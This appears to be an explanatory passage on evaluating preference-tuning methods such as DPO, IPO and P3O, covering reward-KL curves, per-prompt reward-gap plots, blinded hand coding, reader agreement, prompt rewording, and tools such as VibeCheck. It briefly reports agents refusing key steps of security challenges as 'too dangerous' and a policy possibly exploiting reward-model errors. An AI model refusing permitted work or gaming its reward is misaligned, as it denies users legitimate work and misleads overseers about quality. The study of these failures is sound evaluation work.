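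Direct alignment algorithms follow a similar pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found humped curves for DPO, IPO and SLiC (which uses a hinge-shaped loss) at three model sizes from 1B to 6.9B. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes such curves as common.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, tested whether the choice of loss changes the curve. They wrote each loss as a function $f(z)$ with $z=\beta h$, where $h$ is the log-ratio difference between the chosen and rejected responses. For small $h$,

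$$f(\beta h)\approx f(0)+f'(0)\,\beta h+\tfrac{1}{2}f''(0)\,\beta^2h^2.$$

The middle term pushes the chosen response up relative to the rejected one, and the last term holds the policy near the reference model. The relative strength of that restraint is $\beta$ times the size of $f''(0)/f'(0)$:

| Loss | $f(z)$ | Size of $f''(0)/f'(0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | $\log(1+e^{-z})$ | 0.5 |
| Squared (IPO) | $(z-1)^2$ | 1 |
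| Hinge (SLiC) | $\max(0,1-z)$ | 0 |
| Exponential | $e^{-z}$ | 1 |
| Truncated squared | $\max(0,1-z)^2$ | 1 |
| Savage | $1/(1+e^{z})^2$ | 0.5 |

The experiment used summarisation models trained with all six losses and many values of $\beta$, and an 11B preference model in place of human judges. For every loss, win rate rose and then fell as divergence increased, with a similar peak win rate at a similar divergence. The best $\beta$ was about 1 for the two squared losses and mostly about 10 for the others.

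The formula explains only part of this difference in $\beta$. It implies that the logistic loss needs twice the $\beta$ of the squared loss, not ten times. It also predicts the same restraint for the exponential and squared losses, yet their best values of $\beta$ differed. The approximation becomes inaccurate once the policy has moved some distance from the reference model, because only the squared loss pulls back pairs that overshoot a target. The factor of ten is also rough, since the paper elsewhere gives about 1 as the best overall $\beta$ for the logistic loss.

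Comparing DPO and IPO at the same $\beta$ can therefore mean comparing two different points on nearly the same curve. An evaluator also cannot infer the KL divergence from $\beta$. Offline losses restrain the policy on the responses in the data set, and when $\beta$ was small, this restraint was only weakly related to the KL divergence.

The study didn't compare the models prompt by prompt, so the similar curves could still hide different strengths.

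### Online and offline training at equal divergence

In their study of online and offline training, Tang and colleagues kept the loss fixed, using IPO, and changed where the responses came from. They used four data sets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations, and relabelled all the pairs with an 11B preference model. The offline runs trained the policy directly on these pairs. The online runs used the same labels to train a smaller preference model, which then labelled fresh responses from the policy. The researchers also used the 11B model to measure win rates against one fixed opponent on 2,048 prompts.

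Online training generally had a higher win rate than offline training at the same divergence, and its peak win rate was higher on all four data sets, with the largest gaps on summarisation and helpfulness. Tuning is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the online runs used one configuration while the offline results pooled runs with several learning rates, penalties and training lengths. However, the online configuration came partly from earlier work that had tuned it extensively on the summarisation task.

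Both methods learned from the same preference labels, so the cause of the gap wasn't obvious. Tang and colleagues tested five explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training sees more varied responses | Save all the online data, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The offline responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the final online policy | Barely better than the SFT model |
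| Offline policies are less accurate at ranking pairs | Compare ranking accuracy with win rate | Little correlation among offline policies |
| Contrastive losses handle offline data badly | Use SFT on the better response of each pair instead | Gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The policies are too small | Repeat with 3B and 11B policies | Gap shrank slowly |

In the third test, offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the data set's pairs correctly and online policies slightly under 50%, yet the online policies wrote better responses. Cases like this are to be expected given Zhang and Ranganath's distinction between ranking fixed responses and generating good ones.

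The first explanation has more support than the paper's summary suggests. Offline training on the shuffled online data matched online training when the loss was SFT on the better response. With larger policies, it also closed much of the gap on two of the three tasks tested. Variety may therefore matter more for some losses and model sizes than for others.

In a final experiment, offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model, the starting point for training. Tang and colleagues conclude that data closer to the current policy improve offline learning, but the new pairs weren't clearly better than the original data set, which was already close to the SFT model. The experiment is stronger evidence that distant data hurt offline training than that closer data improve it.

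These results mean that comparing an online DPO run with an offline IPO run can't show which loss is better. The source of the responses affected the curve more than the loss did in the other study. The evidence comes from T5 models of up to 11B parameters and a simulated judge, so the size of the gap may differ for current models.

### DPO against P3O

A policy can also gain reward without winning more comparisons. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced P3O, a reinforcement learning method that updates the policy using the difference in reward between two sampled responses. The paper compared P3O with an online form of DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. DPO won 49.5% of comparisons against P3O with the reward model as judge, but 45.4% with GPT-4 as judge.

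The two models had almost the same average reward (−0.298 for DPO and −0.302 for P3O), but DPO's divergence was 12.01 per response and P3O's was 9.83. Wu and colleagues suggest that the extra divergence may have harmed DPO's responses. About half of the extra divergence comes from length, because DPO's responses were 10% longer and divergence is summed over tokens. Per token, DPO's divergence was 0.14 and P3O's was 0.12.

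The Bradley–Terry model allows a further check, because it turns the gap between two average rewards into an approximate predicted win rate:

| Comparison | Average reward gap | Predicted win rate (%) | Win rate according to GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO against P3O | 0.004 | 50.1 | 45.4 |
| P3O against PPO | 0.311 | 57.7 | 57.0 |
| P3O against SFT | 0.893 | 71.0 | 69.3 |

The reward model predicts two of the three results to within two points and overestimates DPO's result by almost five. This is consistent with DPO having exploited errors in the reward model, but the evidence is weak. If GPT-4 judged 280 prompts, the number used for the paper's reward–KL curves on this task, the standard error would be about 3 points. Wu and colleagues also chose the checkpoints with the highest reward rather than ones with equal divergence, and they tuned the learning rate for PPO and reused it for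 the other two algorithms.

### The per-prompt plot

An evaluator can also plot win rate against reward for individual prompts to find those on which the judge and the reward model disagree. This per-prompt plot is based on the definitions of reward and win rate, not on a published study.

For each prompt, the evaluator takes one response from A and one from B, ideally from checkpoints with similar divergence. The reward gap is

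$$g(x)=r(x,y_A)-r(x,y_B),$$

and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A wins with probability $\sigma(g)$. A gap of 0 predicts 50%, a gap of 1 predicts 73% and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. A judge then compares the same two responses. Since one comparison per prompt gives only a win or a loss, the evaluator groups prompts with similar gaps into bins and calculates A's win rate in each. The prediction for a bin is the average of $\sigma(g)$ over its prompts.

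With 1,000 prompts and no ties, the result might look like this (invented figures):

| Reward gap (A minus B) | Prompts | Predicted win rate for A (%) | Observed win rate for A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1.5 | 80 | 13 | 15 |
| −1.5 to −0.5 | 220 | 27 | 28 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 360 | 50 | 51 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 240 | 73 | 45 |
| Above 1.5 | 100 | 87 | 85 |

The reward model predicts that A will win 51% of all comparisons, but A wins 45%. The whole shortfall comes from the fourth bin, where A wins 108 times instead of the predicted 175 or so. The standard error in that bin is 3 points, so chance can't plausibly explain a 28-point gap, and the prompts there are the ones worth reading.

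The reward gap is a better horizontal axis than A's reward alone. Bradley–Terry training uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt, so a reward of 2 on one prompt doesn't necessarily mean a better output than a reward of 1 on another.

The scale of the rewards does matter. If a developer has divided them by their standard deviation, a gap of 1 no longer predicts 73%. The judge may also be less decisive than the people whose preferences trained the reward model. To allow for both, the evaluator can fit

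$$\log\frac{P(\text{A wins})}{P(\text{B wins})}=a+k\,g.$$

If the judge follows the reward model exactly, $a=0$ and $k=1$. With $k=0.5$, a gap of 1 predicts a win rate of only 62%, and the win rates in all the bins move towards 50%. A value of $a$ below zero means that the judge rates A's responses lower than their rewards suggest, whatever the gap. A difference in scale can't explain a bin that lies far from the fitted curve, so such a bin is more interesting than one that departs only from the original prediction.

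### What the plots can't show

A departure shows that the reward model and the judge disagree, but not which is wrong. Reward models are particularly likely to be wrong about a policy that was trained against them. In the online runs by Tang and colleagues, the smaller preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from that model's training data. If A was trained with the reward model on the horizontal axis and B wasn't, A's rewards may be inflated. The comparison is fairer with a reward model that neither algorithm used, and human labels on a sample of the prompts can help determine whether the reward model or the judge is right.

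Bins with few prompts can produce false alarms. If a bin contains 11 prompts and the true win rate is 73%, A will still win on five or fewer of them about 5% of the time. With 20 such bins, an evaluator should expect roughly one to have a result this low by chance. Merging neighbouring bins reduces the noise but can hide a narrow dip.

The KL divergence measures how much the policy has changed, not how the change affects quality. If the reference model opens a response with "Certainly!" 1% of the time and the trained policy always does, this change alone adds ln 100, or about 4.6, to the divergence, which is about twice the difference between DPO and P3O. It might make no difference to users, while a much smaller change in probability could introduce a factual error.

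The plots also don't show why a departure occurs. The 240 prompts in the fourth bin might ask for code, or A's answers to them might be too long. The evaluator can't tell which from the reward gap and has to read a sample of the responses.

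## Choosing and classifying examples by hand

Reading responses is how an evaluator learns what separates two models, but the way they choose the responses can decide what they find. Anyone who browses 1,000 prompts for a striking difference will come across one, even between two runs of the same algorithm. The following procedure limits that risk:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from each model (five, for example) and have the judge compare them in pairs.
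2. Record the result of every comparison, including ties.
3. Draw a random sample of prompts. Then add extra prompts with discordant or surprising results, such as those from a bin that departs from the reward model's predictions.
4. Hide which model wrote which response.
5. Divide the selected prompts into two halves at random. Read one half and write codes, which are categories such as "ignores a length limit".
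6. Apply the finished codes to the other half, with a second reader, and count how often each code occurs.
7. Adjust the counts for the extra prompts.

### Cases that arise by chance

Suppose A and B are equally good on every prompt, so each has an even chance of winning any comparison. If each of the five comparisons uses a new response from each model, A wins all five with probability $(1/2)^5$, or 1 in 32. On 1,000 prompts, A will win all five comparisons about 31 times, and B will do so on about 31 other prompts. Any of these roughly 62 prompts would look like a clear case of one algorithm beating the other.

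An evaluator should compare the number of clean sweeps with this figure before reading any of them. If A sweeps 35 prompts, chance may explain them all. If A sweeps 90, most of them probably reflect a real advantage, but up to about 31 could be luck, and the evaluator can't tell which from the responses alone.

A second batch of five responses from each model will remove most of the lucky cases. If the models are equal on a prompt, A has a 1 in 32 chance of sweeping it again, so only about one of the 31 lucky cases should remain. If A truly wins 95% of the time on a prompt, it will sweep again 77% of the time. The evaluator should choose cases using the first batch and report the win rate from the second, because choosing the most extreme results inflates the first batch's win rate.

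It also helps to compare all five of A's responses with all five of B's, which gives 25 comparisons per prompt. If the judge ranks responses consistently, A wins all 25 only when its responses take the top five of the ten places. There are 252 ways to divide the places between the two models, so if the models are equal, this should happen on about 4 prompts in 1,000. The method needs five times as many judgements but no extra responses.

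Extra responses don't replace extra training seeds, because all of A's responses still come from a single training run.

### How many prompts to read

If a pattern occurs in a share $p$ of prompts, a random sample of $n$ prompts misses it completely with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, $n$ has to be large enough to bring this below 5%:

| Share of prompts with the pattern (%) | Random prompts needed |
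|---|---|
| 10 | 29 |
| 5 | 59 |
| 2 | 149 |
| 1 | 299 |

These numbers are minimums, because a reader may not recognise a pattern the first time. To have a 95% chance of seeing a pattern at least three times when it occurs on 5% of prompts, a reader needs 124 prompts.

Published analyses tend to be around this size. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Errudite*, surveyed ten papers in which researchers sorted a model's errors by hand. The samples ranged from 50 to 200 errors, with an average of 85.5, and often covered less than 5% of all errors. A sample of 85 has an 82% chance of including a pattern that occurs in 2% of errors. Samples this small are much less useful for measuring how common a pattern is. If a code applies to 10 of 50 errors, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from 11% to 33%.

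The same study also shows why an evaluator should read successes as well as failures. It examined a model that answered questions by selecting words from a passage. Four of the ten specialists who took part suspected that other names of the right type distracted the model. For example, it might pick another composer in the passage when asked who wrote a piece of music. The researchers found 192 errors that fitted this description, 5.7% of the total. But the model was right 79% of the time when the passage contained such a distractor, compared with 80% for all questions whose answer was a name, date or similar item, so distractors appeared in many errors because they were common in the passages.

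A comparison of A and B can go wrong in the same way. If 30% of A's losses are on requests for poems, that figure means little without the same figure for A's wins. The random part of the sample provides it.

The extra prompts also supply enough examples of unusual behaviour to describe it. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) suggest sampling cases with extreme scores, scores close to the pass mark, or scores that varied a lot between attempts. They also recommend oversampling rare but important categories, such as conversations about a mental health crisis. Their guide, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and other organisations, mostly concerns records of AI agents at work, but the advice applies equally to single responses.

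They give an example in which agents scored unexpectedly low on a set of computer security challenges. When the researchers read some of the failed attempts, they found that agents had refused key steps as "too dangerous". These refusals had been scored as failures, which made them look like a lack of ability.

### Hiding which model wrote what

A reader who expects A to be more accurate will notice B's mistakes more easily. To prevent this, someone else (or a short program) should label the responses 1 and 2, shuffle the labels separately for each prompt, and remove the judge's verdict. Dubois and colleagues similarly advise that readers should not know what result the researcher expects and should see the examples in random order.

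Hiding the names may not be enough if the models write very differently. *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (Just, Jin and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO with the paper's own variant, RDPO, which also trains the model on written explanations of why the chosen response is better. After training on one of the two data sets, DPO's responses were on average more than five times as long as RDPO's, so a reader would learn to tell the two apart within a few pairs.

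To check whether blinding worked, the evaluator can ask readers to guess which model wrote each response. It worked if they are right about half the time, but if they are right 90% of the time, the evaluator should rely on codes that leave little room for opinion. Mixing all the responses together and coding them one at a time also makes it harder to favour one side of a pair.

### Writing codes

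A code needs a definition that another reader could apply without asking questions. Wu and colleagues give the example of replacing "long" questions with questions "longer than 20 tokens". For model responses, the change might look like this:

| First attempt | Usable code |
|---|---|
| Too long | Exceeds a length limit stated in the prompt |
| Makes things up | States a name, date or number that contradicts the prompt or a named reference source |
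| Preachy | Adds a warning or moral judgement that the user didn't request |
| Misses the point | Leaves the prompt's final question unanswered |

The *Errudite* study shows how much the share of errors in a category depends on the category's definition. An earlier paper had labelled some errors as "imprecise answer boundaries", meaning roughly that the model selected slightly too many or too few words. Wu and colleagues asked their ten participants to turn this description into an exact rule. One participant allowed the answer to be off by up to two tokens at either end, which covered 22.1% of all errors. Another required a high overlap with the correct answer, which covered 13.8%. Across all participants, the rules covered between 13.8% and 45.2% of errors. Participants were nevertheless very confident that they had reproduced the original category, rating their success at 4.8 out of 5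 on average.

Some behaviours need to be coded at several levels. For refusals, Dubois and colleagues distinguish between an agent that refuses at first but then makes real progress, one that avoids the task without saying so, and one that never attempts it. They also recommend an "other" category for examples that fit no existing code, because these can reveal a code that the reader missed.

Coding each response separately is better than recording why one is better, because it lets the evaluator count the prompts on which only one model's response has a given code. Suppose that, in a random sample of 200 prompts, only A's response exceeds a length limit on 24 prompts and only B's does on 9 (invented figures). McNemar's statistic is (24 − 9)²/(24 + 9), or 6.8, and a value at least this large would occur by chance about 0.9% of the time. That is convincing for a single code chosen in advance.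 If the evaluator tested ten codes, however, the Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold from 5% to 0.5%, and this result would miss it.

### Counting on prompts that didn't suggest the code

A code will seem more important in the prompts that suggested it than in new ones. Suppose a reader studies 100 of A's wins and 100 of B's and notices 20 features of the prompts, such as asking for a list or mentioning a date, each with a true rate of 10% in both groups. By chance alone, the feature with the biggest lead among A's wins will appear about 8 percentage points more common there than among B's. The reader will naturally turn that feature into a code, but its expected lead in a new set of prompts is zero.

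The reader divides the prompts into two halves, one for discovery and one for counting. During discovery, they can look at anything, change definitions and follow hunches. Before opening the counting half, they finalise the list of codes and the wording of each one. If they find a problem with a definition while counting, they can correct it, but they then need new prompts to count on. Very similar prompts, such as two versions of the same riddle, should go in the same half.

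Dubois and colleagues make the same distinction. They regard reading as essential but say that exploration alone can't establish rigorous evidence, which requires systematic analysis across many examples. The checklist for designing benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* (2025) includes both qualitative and quantitative analysis of common failures, and a check on whether the failures correlate with something other than the ability under test. For example, failures coded as arithmetic errors might occur mostly on prompts with badly formatted tables.

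### Agreement between readers

A second reader shows whether a code means the same thing to someone else. The two readers should work independently on the counting half. In an invented example, they code 200 pairs of responses for whether the responses disagree about a fact:

| | Second reader applies the code | Second reader doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First reader applies the code | 45 | 15 |
| First reader doesn't | 15 | 125 |

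They agree on 170 pairs, or 85%. But some of this agreement would occur even if they applied the code at random. Each reader applies it to 30% of pairs, so by chance both would apply it to 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% and neither would apply it to 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, which adds up to 58%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the readers achieved:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.85-0.58}{1-0.58}\approx0.64.$$

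Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With 200 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for this kappa runs from about 0.52 to 0.76.

Kappa is most useful for rare codes. Suppose each reader applies a code to 10 of the 200 pairs, but they have only two of those pairs in common. They still agree on 92% of pairs, mostly because both leave the same 182 pairs uncoded. Kappa is only 0.16, which suggests that they are using the code differently. The same thing happened when *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) compared the labels that three language models gave to the same answers. For one category, the models agreed often because they labelled nearly every answer "false", but they disagreed on which answers were exceptions.

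Very rare codes have too few examples to estimate agreement. For this reason, *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025) left out codes that applied to less than 1% of its data. In a sample of 200 pairs, such a code would appear about twice at most.

There is no fixed threshold for an acceptable kappa. *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* (2025) uses a common scale on which 0.60 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement and anything higher is "excellent". *Statistically Significant Results* treats 0.60 as a standard minimum but notes that many texts argue for 0.80. Experts can fall well short of either. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four expert annotators judged failures in groups of AI agents. They reached only 0.398 on one category, whose typical failures included stating an incorrect count without confirming it. (The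 figure is a Fleiss' kappa, which works for more than two readers.)

*Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes* (2026) uses these scales only as reference points. It also looks at the size and direction of disagreements and examines some individually. This is good practice because the same kappa can have different causes. If the first reader applies a code far more often than the second, the definition probably has an unclear boundary. If both readers apply it equally often but to different pairs, they may have understood it differently.

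The evaluator can also show how much the disagreement affects the count. In the invented example, both readers gave the code to 45 pairs, and at least one reader gave it to 75, so its rate is between 22.5% and 37.5%. If A's lead over B on this code disappears within that range, the evaluator shouldn't rely on that lead.

High agreement doesn't make a code correct, because two readers who both trust a confident tone may miss the same false statement. As *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) explains, kappa equals chance-corrected accuracy only if we treat one reader as the ground truth. For factual codes, one careful reader with a reference book may be more accurate than three readers without one.

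### Correcting for the extra prompts

Oversampling makes unusual behaviour look more common than it is unless the evaluator corrects the counts. In an invented example, the counting half contains 100 surprising prompts and 900 ordinary ones. The evaluator reads all the surprising prompts and a random 100 of the ordinary ones. A code applies to 40 of the surprising prompts and 5 of the sampled ordinary ones.

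The code appears in 45 of the 200 prompts, or 22.5%. But each ordinary prompt in the sample stands for nine in the full set, so the estimated total is 40 + 9 × 5 = 85 out of 1,000, or 8.5%. In general, with $w_s$ as the share of all prompts in group $s$ and $\hat p_s$ as the rate of the code among those read in that group,

$$\hat p=\sum_s w_s\,\hat p_s=0.1\times0.40+0.9\times0.05=0.085.$$

The correction requires knowing each group's share of the full set, so the evaluator must record every comparison, including the unremarkable ones. Someone who saves only the interesting prompts can't calculate the 8.5%.

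The code is eight times as common on surprising prompts as on ordinary ones, so it is a good candidate for explaining the surprising ones. But in the weighted figures, more than half of its estimated occurrences (45 of 85) are on ordinary prompts, where it didn't lead to a surprising result. An explanation of the surprising prompts also has to account for these cases.

Oversampling provides more examples with the code. The set here contains 45, whereas a plain random sample of 200 would contain about 17. Oversampling doesn't make the overall rate more precise, as the standard error is about 2 percentage points with either method.

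### Hand-picked examples

Many papers include a few responses in an appendix to illustrate how their algorithm differs from another. Just and colleagues do this for DPO and RDPO. They tested the models on 512 prompts per data set, with GPT-4o as the judge, and RDPO's win rate against DPO rose above 60% on both sets with more training data. In the appendix, they show responses to four prompts but don't explain how they chose them.

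The four examples are less than 1% of the 512 comparisons. If RDPO won 60% of the comparisons and there were no ties, DPO would still have won about 205, more than enough to choose four examples that favour DPO. The examples therefore can't show how often RDPO gives a better response, or how often it wins for the reasons they illustrate.

Three of the examples are supposed to show that the DPO model writes too much or strays from the request. The clearest is a reading question about where a narrator will be in a few months. Both models answer correctly that she will probably be in Finland, but the DPO model also discusses how to maintain a long-distance relationship. In another example, the prompt asks for a tweet expressing one sentiment, and the DPO model writes tweets for all the sentiments.

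The third is open to interpretation. In the prompt, the user asks for an opinion on Britain leaving the EU, asks again in slightly different words, and then asks whether the two questions are the same. Just and colleagues criticise DPO's response for including a personal opinion. One reader might apply the code "adds an opinion that the user didn't request", while another might point out that the user asked for one twice. A second reader and a written definition would have revealed the disagreement.

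In the last example, the task is to write an article based on a single sentence, which says that Jack Tector and Nathan Smith have received their first call-up to the Irish cricket team. Just and colleagues include it to show that RDPO can write at length when the task requires it. The paper doesn't discuss the facts that both articles add to the prompt. DPO's article gives Tector's age as 23 and Smith's as 21, while RDPO's gives Tector's as 21 and Smith's as 23, so at least one article must be wrong about each player. RDPO's article also adds a home county for each man and a debut year for Tector.

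This matters because the paper claims that RDPO reduces hallucination, the invention of false information. The main evidence is accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, where RDPO's lead over DPO was 0.8 points after training on one data set and 1.6 on the other. Answering a trivia question is a different task from writing an article with too little information. An evaluator could test the claim on a random sample of article-writing prompts by counting the biographical details in each output that the prompt doesn't supply and a reference source contradicts.

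Printed examples are useful even without a selection rule. One example can prove that something can happen, or disprove a claim that it never does. Examples also make a code easier to understand and suggest what to count next. Readers can sometimes notice things in them that the authors missed, as with the cricketers' ages.

Printed examples are stronger evidence when the paper states how they were chosen. A paper could print the first ten prompts from a random sample and the seed that produced it. Or it could print one random example of each hand-assigned code, beside how often that code occurred for each model, and include prompts on which the new algorithm lost.

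### Whether a case survives rewording

Every case so far depends on one wording of the prompt, and the result might change if a user asked for the same thing in other words. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, measured how often this happens. They define the accessibility of a question as the probability that a model answers it correctly across wordings with the same meaning. If a model succeeds on $c$ of $m$ tested wordings, the estimate is $\hat A=c/m$. The spread of these values over a benchmark is the model's accessibility profile.

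To build the profiles, the researchers had a language model rewrite each question, then discarded versions that were nearly identical to the original or that other models judged to have a different meaning. Human annotators agreed with this filter on about 97% to 98% of the pairs they checked. The researchers tested 18 to 21 models on each of six benchmarks, with at least five wordings per question.

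For the median model, success depended on the wording for 55% of the questions in TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and for about 20% in GSM8K. The original wording gave the opposite result from most of the others on 15.3% of TruthfulQA questions, 11.3% of MMLU questions and 3.4% of GSM8K questions, again for the median model. Faghih and colleagues warn that an error analysis based on such questions will give a false impression of how the model usually behaves.

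Sampling more responses to the original prompt doesn't solve this problem. In a smaller experiment with four models, the researchers collected five responses to each of seven wordings. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, responses differed in correctness more often between wordings than between repeated samples of the same wording. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% between wordings and 6.6% within the same wording. So even if A wins five out of five on a prompt and the result holds in a second batch of five, it can still depend on one phrase in the prompt.

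The same idea works for comparing two algorithms. The evaluator writes ten rewordings of each prompt that looks like a case, has both models answer each rewording once, and judges the results. They also collect ten new pairs of responses to the original wording, to separate the effect of wording from luck. These are three possible outcomes for prompts that A swept in the first batch (invented figures):

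| A's wins, original wording again | A's wins, ten rewordings | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | A is better at this request |
| 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | A's advantage depends on the original wording |
| 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | The first result was luck |

If the models were equal, A would win nine or more of ten rewordings only about 1% of the time. Checking 40 cases takes 800 comparisons. Rewordings of open-ended requests need care, because a small change such as "write a brief article" instead of "write an article" alters the task.

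A case that depends on wording can still matter. If B fails whenever a user phrases a request as a yes/no question, users will encounter that failure, but the code should describe the phrasing rather than the topic.

Two models with the same average accuracy can also rank differently depending on whether they must answer a question correctly under at least one wording or under all of them. Suppose model A answers half the questions correctly under every wording and the other half under none, while model B answers every question correctly under half of its wordings. Both average 50% accuracy. With five random wordings of each question, A gets at least one right on 50% of questions and all five right on the same 50%. B gets at least one right on 97% of questions but all five right on only 3%.

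Real models show milder versions of this contrast. Faghih and colleagues examined 118 pairs of models whose average accessibility differed by no more than 2 points. In 53% of the pairs, one model more often succeeded on at least one of five wordings of a request, while the other more often succeeded on all five. The study compared model sizes, reasoning modes and prompting methods, so it doesn't show whether preference algorithms differ in this way. A language model wrote the rewordings, so they may not match how people phrase their requests.

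Rewording a prompt keeps its meaning the same, but to test a suspected trigger, the evaluator has to change or remove it. Wu and colleagues tested the 192 errors that seemed to involve a distractor by replacing the wrongly chosen name with a meaningless symbol. The model then found the correct answer 48% of the time. It chose a different wrong answer 29% of the time, usually another distractor, and in the remaining 23% it selected the same position in the text, which now contained the symbol. Distractors therefore explained many of these errors, but the 23% had some other cause that reading the original responses hadn't revealed.

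## Finding differences automatically with language models

People reading by hand rarely cover more than a few hundred prompts. A language model can read every pair of responses, propose differences such as "A uses more headings than B", and check each proposal on new prompts. Like codes written by hand, these proposals are hypotheses that need testing on prompts other than the ones they came from.

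### VibeCheck

Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, look for what they call vibes, meaning traits such as tone or formatting on which one response can rank above another. The inputs are a set of prompts, both models' responses, and a label for the preferred response to each prompt. The method has six steps:

1. GPT-4o reads 20 prompts with both responses, usually five at a time, and lists traits on which the models differ. It describes the low and high end of each trait, such as "formal" and "friendly".
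2. GPT-4o merges overlapping traits until about ten remain.
3. Two cheaper models judge every pair of responses on every trait. The score is 1 if A ranks higher, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are similar or the trait doesn't apply.
4. The program drops a trait if Cohen's kappa between the judges is below 0.2, or if the trait's average score is within 0.05 of zero. This average is the separability score.
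5. Two simple classifiers use the remaining scores to predict which model wrote each response and which response the user preferred.
6. GPT-4o looks for further traits in the prompts where the classifier picked the wrong model, and the process repeats, usually for three rounds in total.

Dunlap and colleagues assume that the traits GPT-4o proposes will matter to users. They measure afterwards how well the traits predict preferences, but do not remove those that fail to predict them.

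The main test compared Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on conversations from Chatbot Arena. The average kappa was 0.46. Among the ten main traits it ranged from 0.32 for personal pronouns to 0.64 for bold and italic text. A program can count pronouns exactly, so there is no need to rely on judges for that trait. These are the results on held-out prompts from all four model comparisons:

| Comparison | Identifies the model (%) | Predicts the preferred response (%) | Win rate of the more popular model (%) |
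|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, Llama 3 against GPT-4 and Claude | 80 | 61 | 50 |
| News summaries, Command X against TNLG v2 | 71.3 | 61.4 | 71.1 |
| Mathematics, GPT-4o against Llama 3 405B | 97.1 | 72.8 | 76 |
| Image captions, GPT-4V against Gemini 1.5 Flash | 99.1 | 89.0 | 80 |

The last column shows how often someone would be right by always choosing the more popular model. On mathematics and summaries, this rule predicts preferences at least as well as the traits do. On Chatbot Arena, the traits that VibeCheck found reached 61%, a real but modest improvement on 50%, but a ready-made list of ten traits did equally well. VibeCheck's traits were better only at identifying the model (80%, compared with 72% for the ready-made list). A trait can therefore separate two models clearly without explaining why users prefer one of them. Users supplied the preferences only for Chatbot Arena,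 while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied them for the other three comparisons.

Llama 3's overall result on Chatbot Arena was even, but it won 57% of the comparisons on writing and 44% of those on science and coding. Humour and expressive emotion were associated with being preferred on writing prompts and with being rejected on technical ones.

Dunlap and colleagues also tested VibeCheck on differences between ChatGPT's answers and human answers that 200 human annotators had already described. It found most of them, but missed that ChatGPT sometimes invents facts and that people stray from the question more often than ChatGPT does. Checking whether a fact is invented requires knowledge that may not be in either response.

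VibeCheck works best when the models differ in ways that show up on many prompts. Training the same starting model with two different losses may not produce such common differences. If a trait separates the models on 5% of prompts, a sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing no example of it. The evaluator can use a larger sample, or fill it with discordant prompts and prompts from a surprising bin. Repeated runs can also produce different traits, so the discovery stage is worth running several times.

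### BehaviorBox

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares the models' probabilities instead of their responses. Both models process the same existing text, and the method looks for kinds of words to which one model assigns a much higher probability than the other.

For each word or punctuation mark, the program records 768 numbers that represent it in context, plus its probability under each model. The program then trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each list of numbers with a few active features out of thousands and rebuilds the list from them. Each feature is active on only a small share of the words and marks, so those that activate it most strongly often have something recognisable in common. For example, they may all be exclamation marks after emotional statements.

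The program keeps a feature if the median gap between the two models' probabilities is above 0.1, or if one model's probability is typically more than 2.7 times the other's. The second test lets the method pick up differences on rare words, where one model might assign a probability of 0.001 and the other 0.004. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then writes a label for each group of words and checks it in a second pass. Tjuatja and Neubig corrected inaccurate labels by hand and discarded groups that made no sense.

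They used about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and academic papers. Two of their comparisons were between a base model, which has had no post-training, and its post-trained version:

| | Llama 2 7B and its Chat version | OLMo 2 7B and its DPO version |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity before and after post-training (lower is better) | 9.9 and 13.9 | 9.8 and 12.8 |
| Base model better at | Source attributions, archive formatting | Words about influence and obstacles, some individual names |
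| Post-trained model better at | Narrative style, web markup, some grammatical constructions | Set phrases such as "have a word with" |

The Chat version had worse perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text on average, but it was better on 17 of the 26 features the method found. In both families, the post-trained model was better at predicting conversational phrases and common multi-word constructions. These comparisons cover all of post-training, which for the OLMo model included SFT before DPO, so they don't isolate the effect of a preference loss.

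Models that assign different probabilities to existing text may not differ in what they write. To check this, Tjuatja and Neubig chose eight strings from features that separated Llama 2 13B from OLMo 2 13B, then counted them in 500 free generations from each model. Six of the eight counts differed significantly in the predicted direction. The two models came from different developers, so the number might be lower for two models that differ only in their loss.

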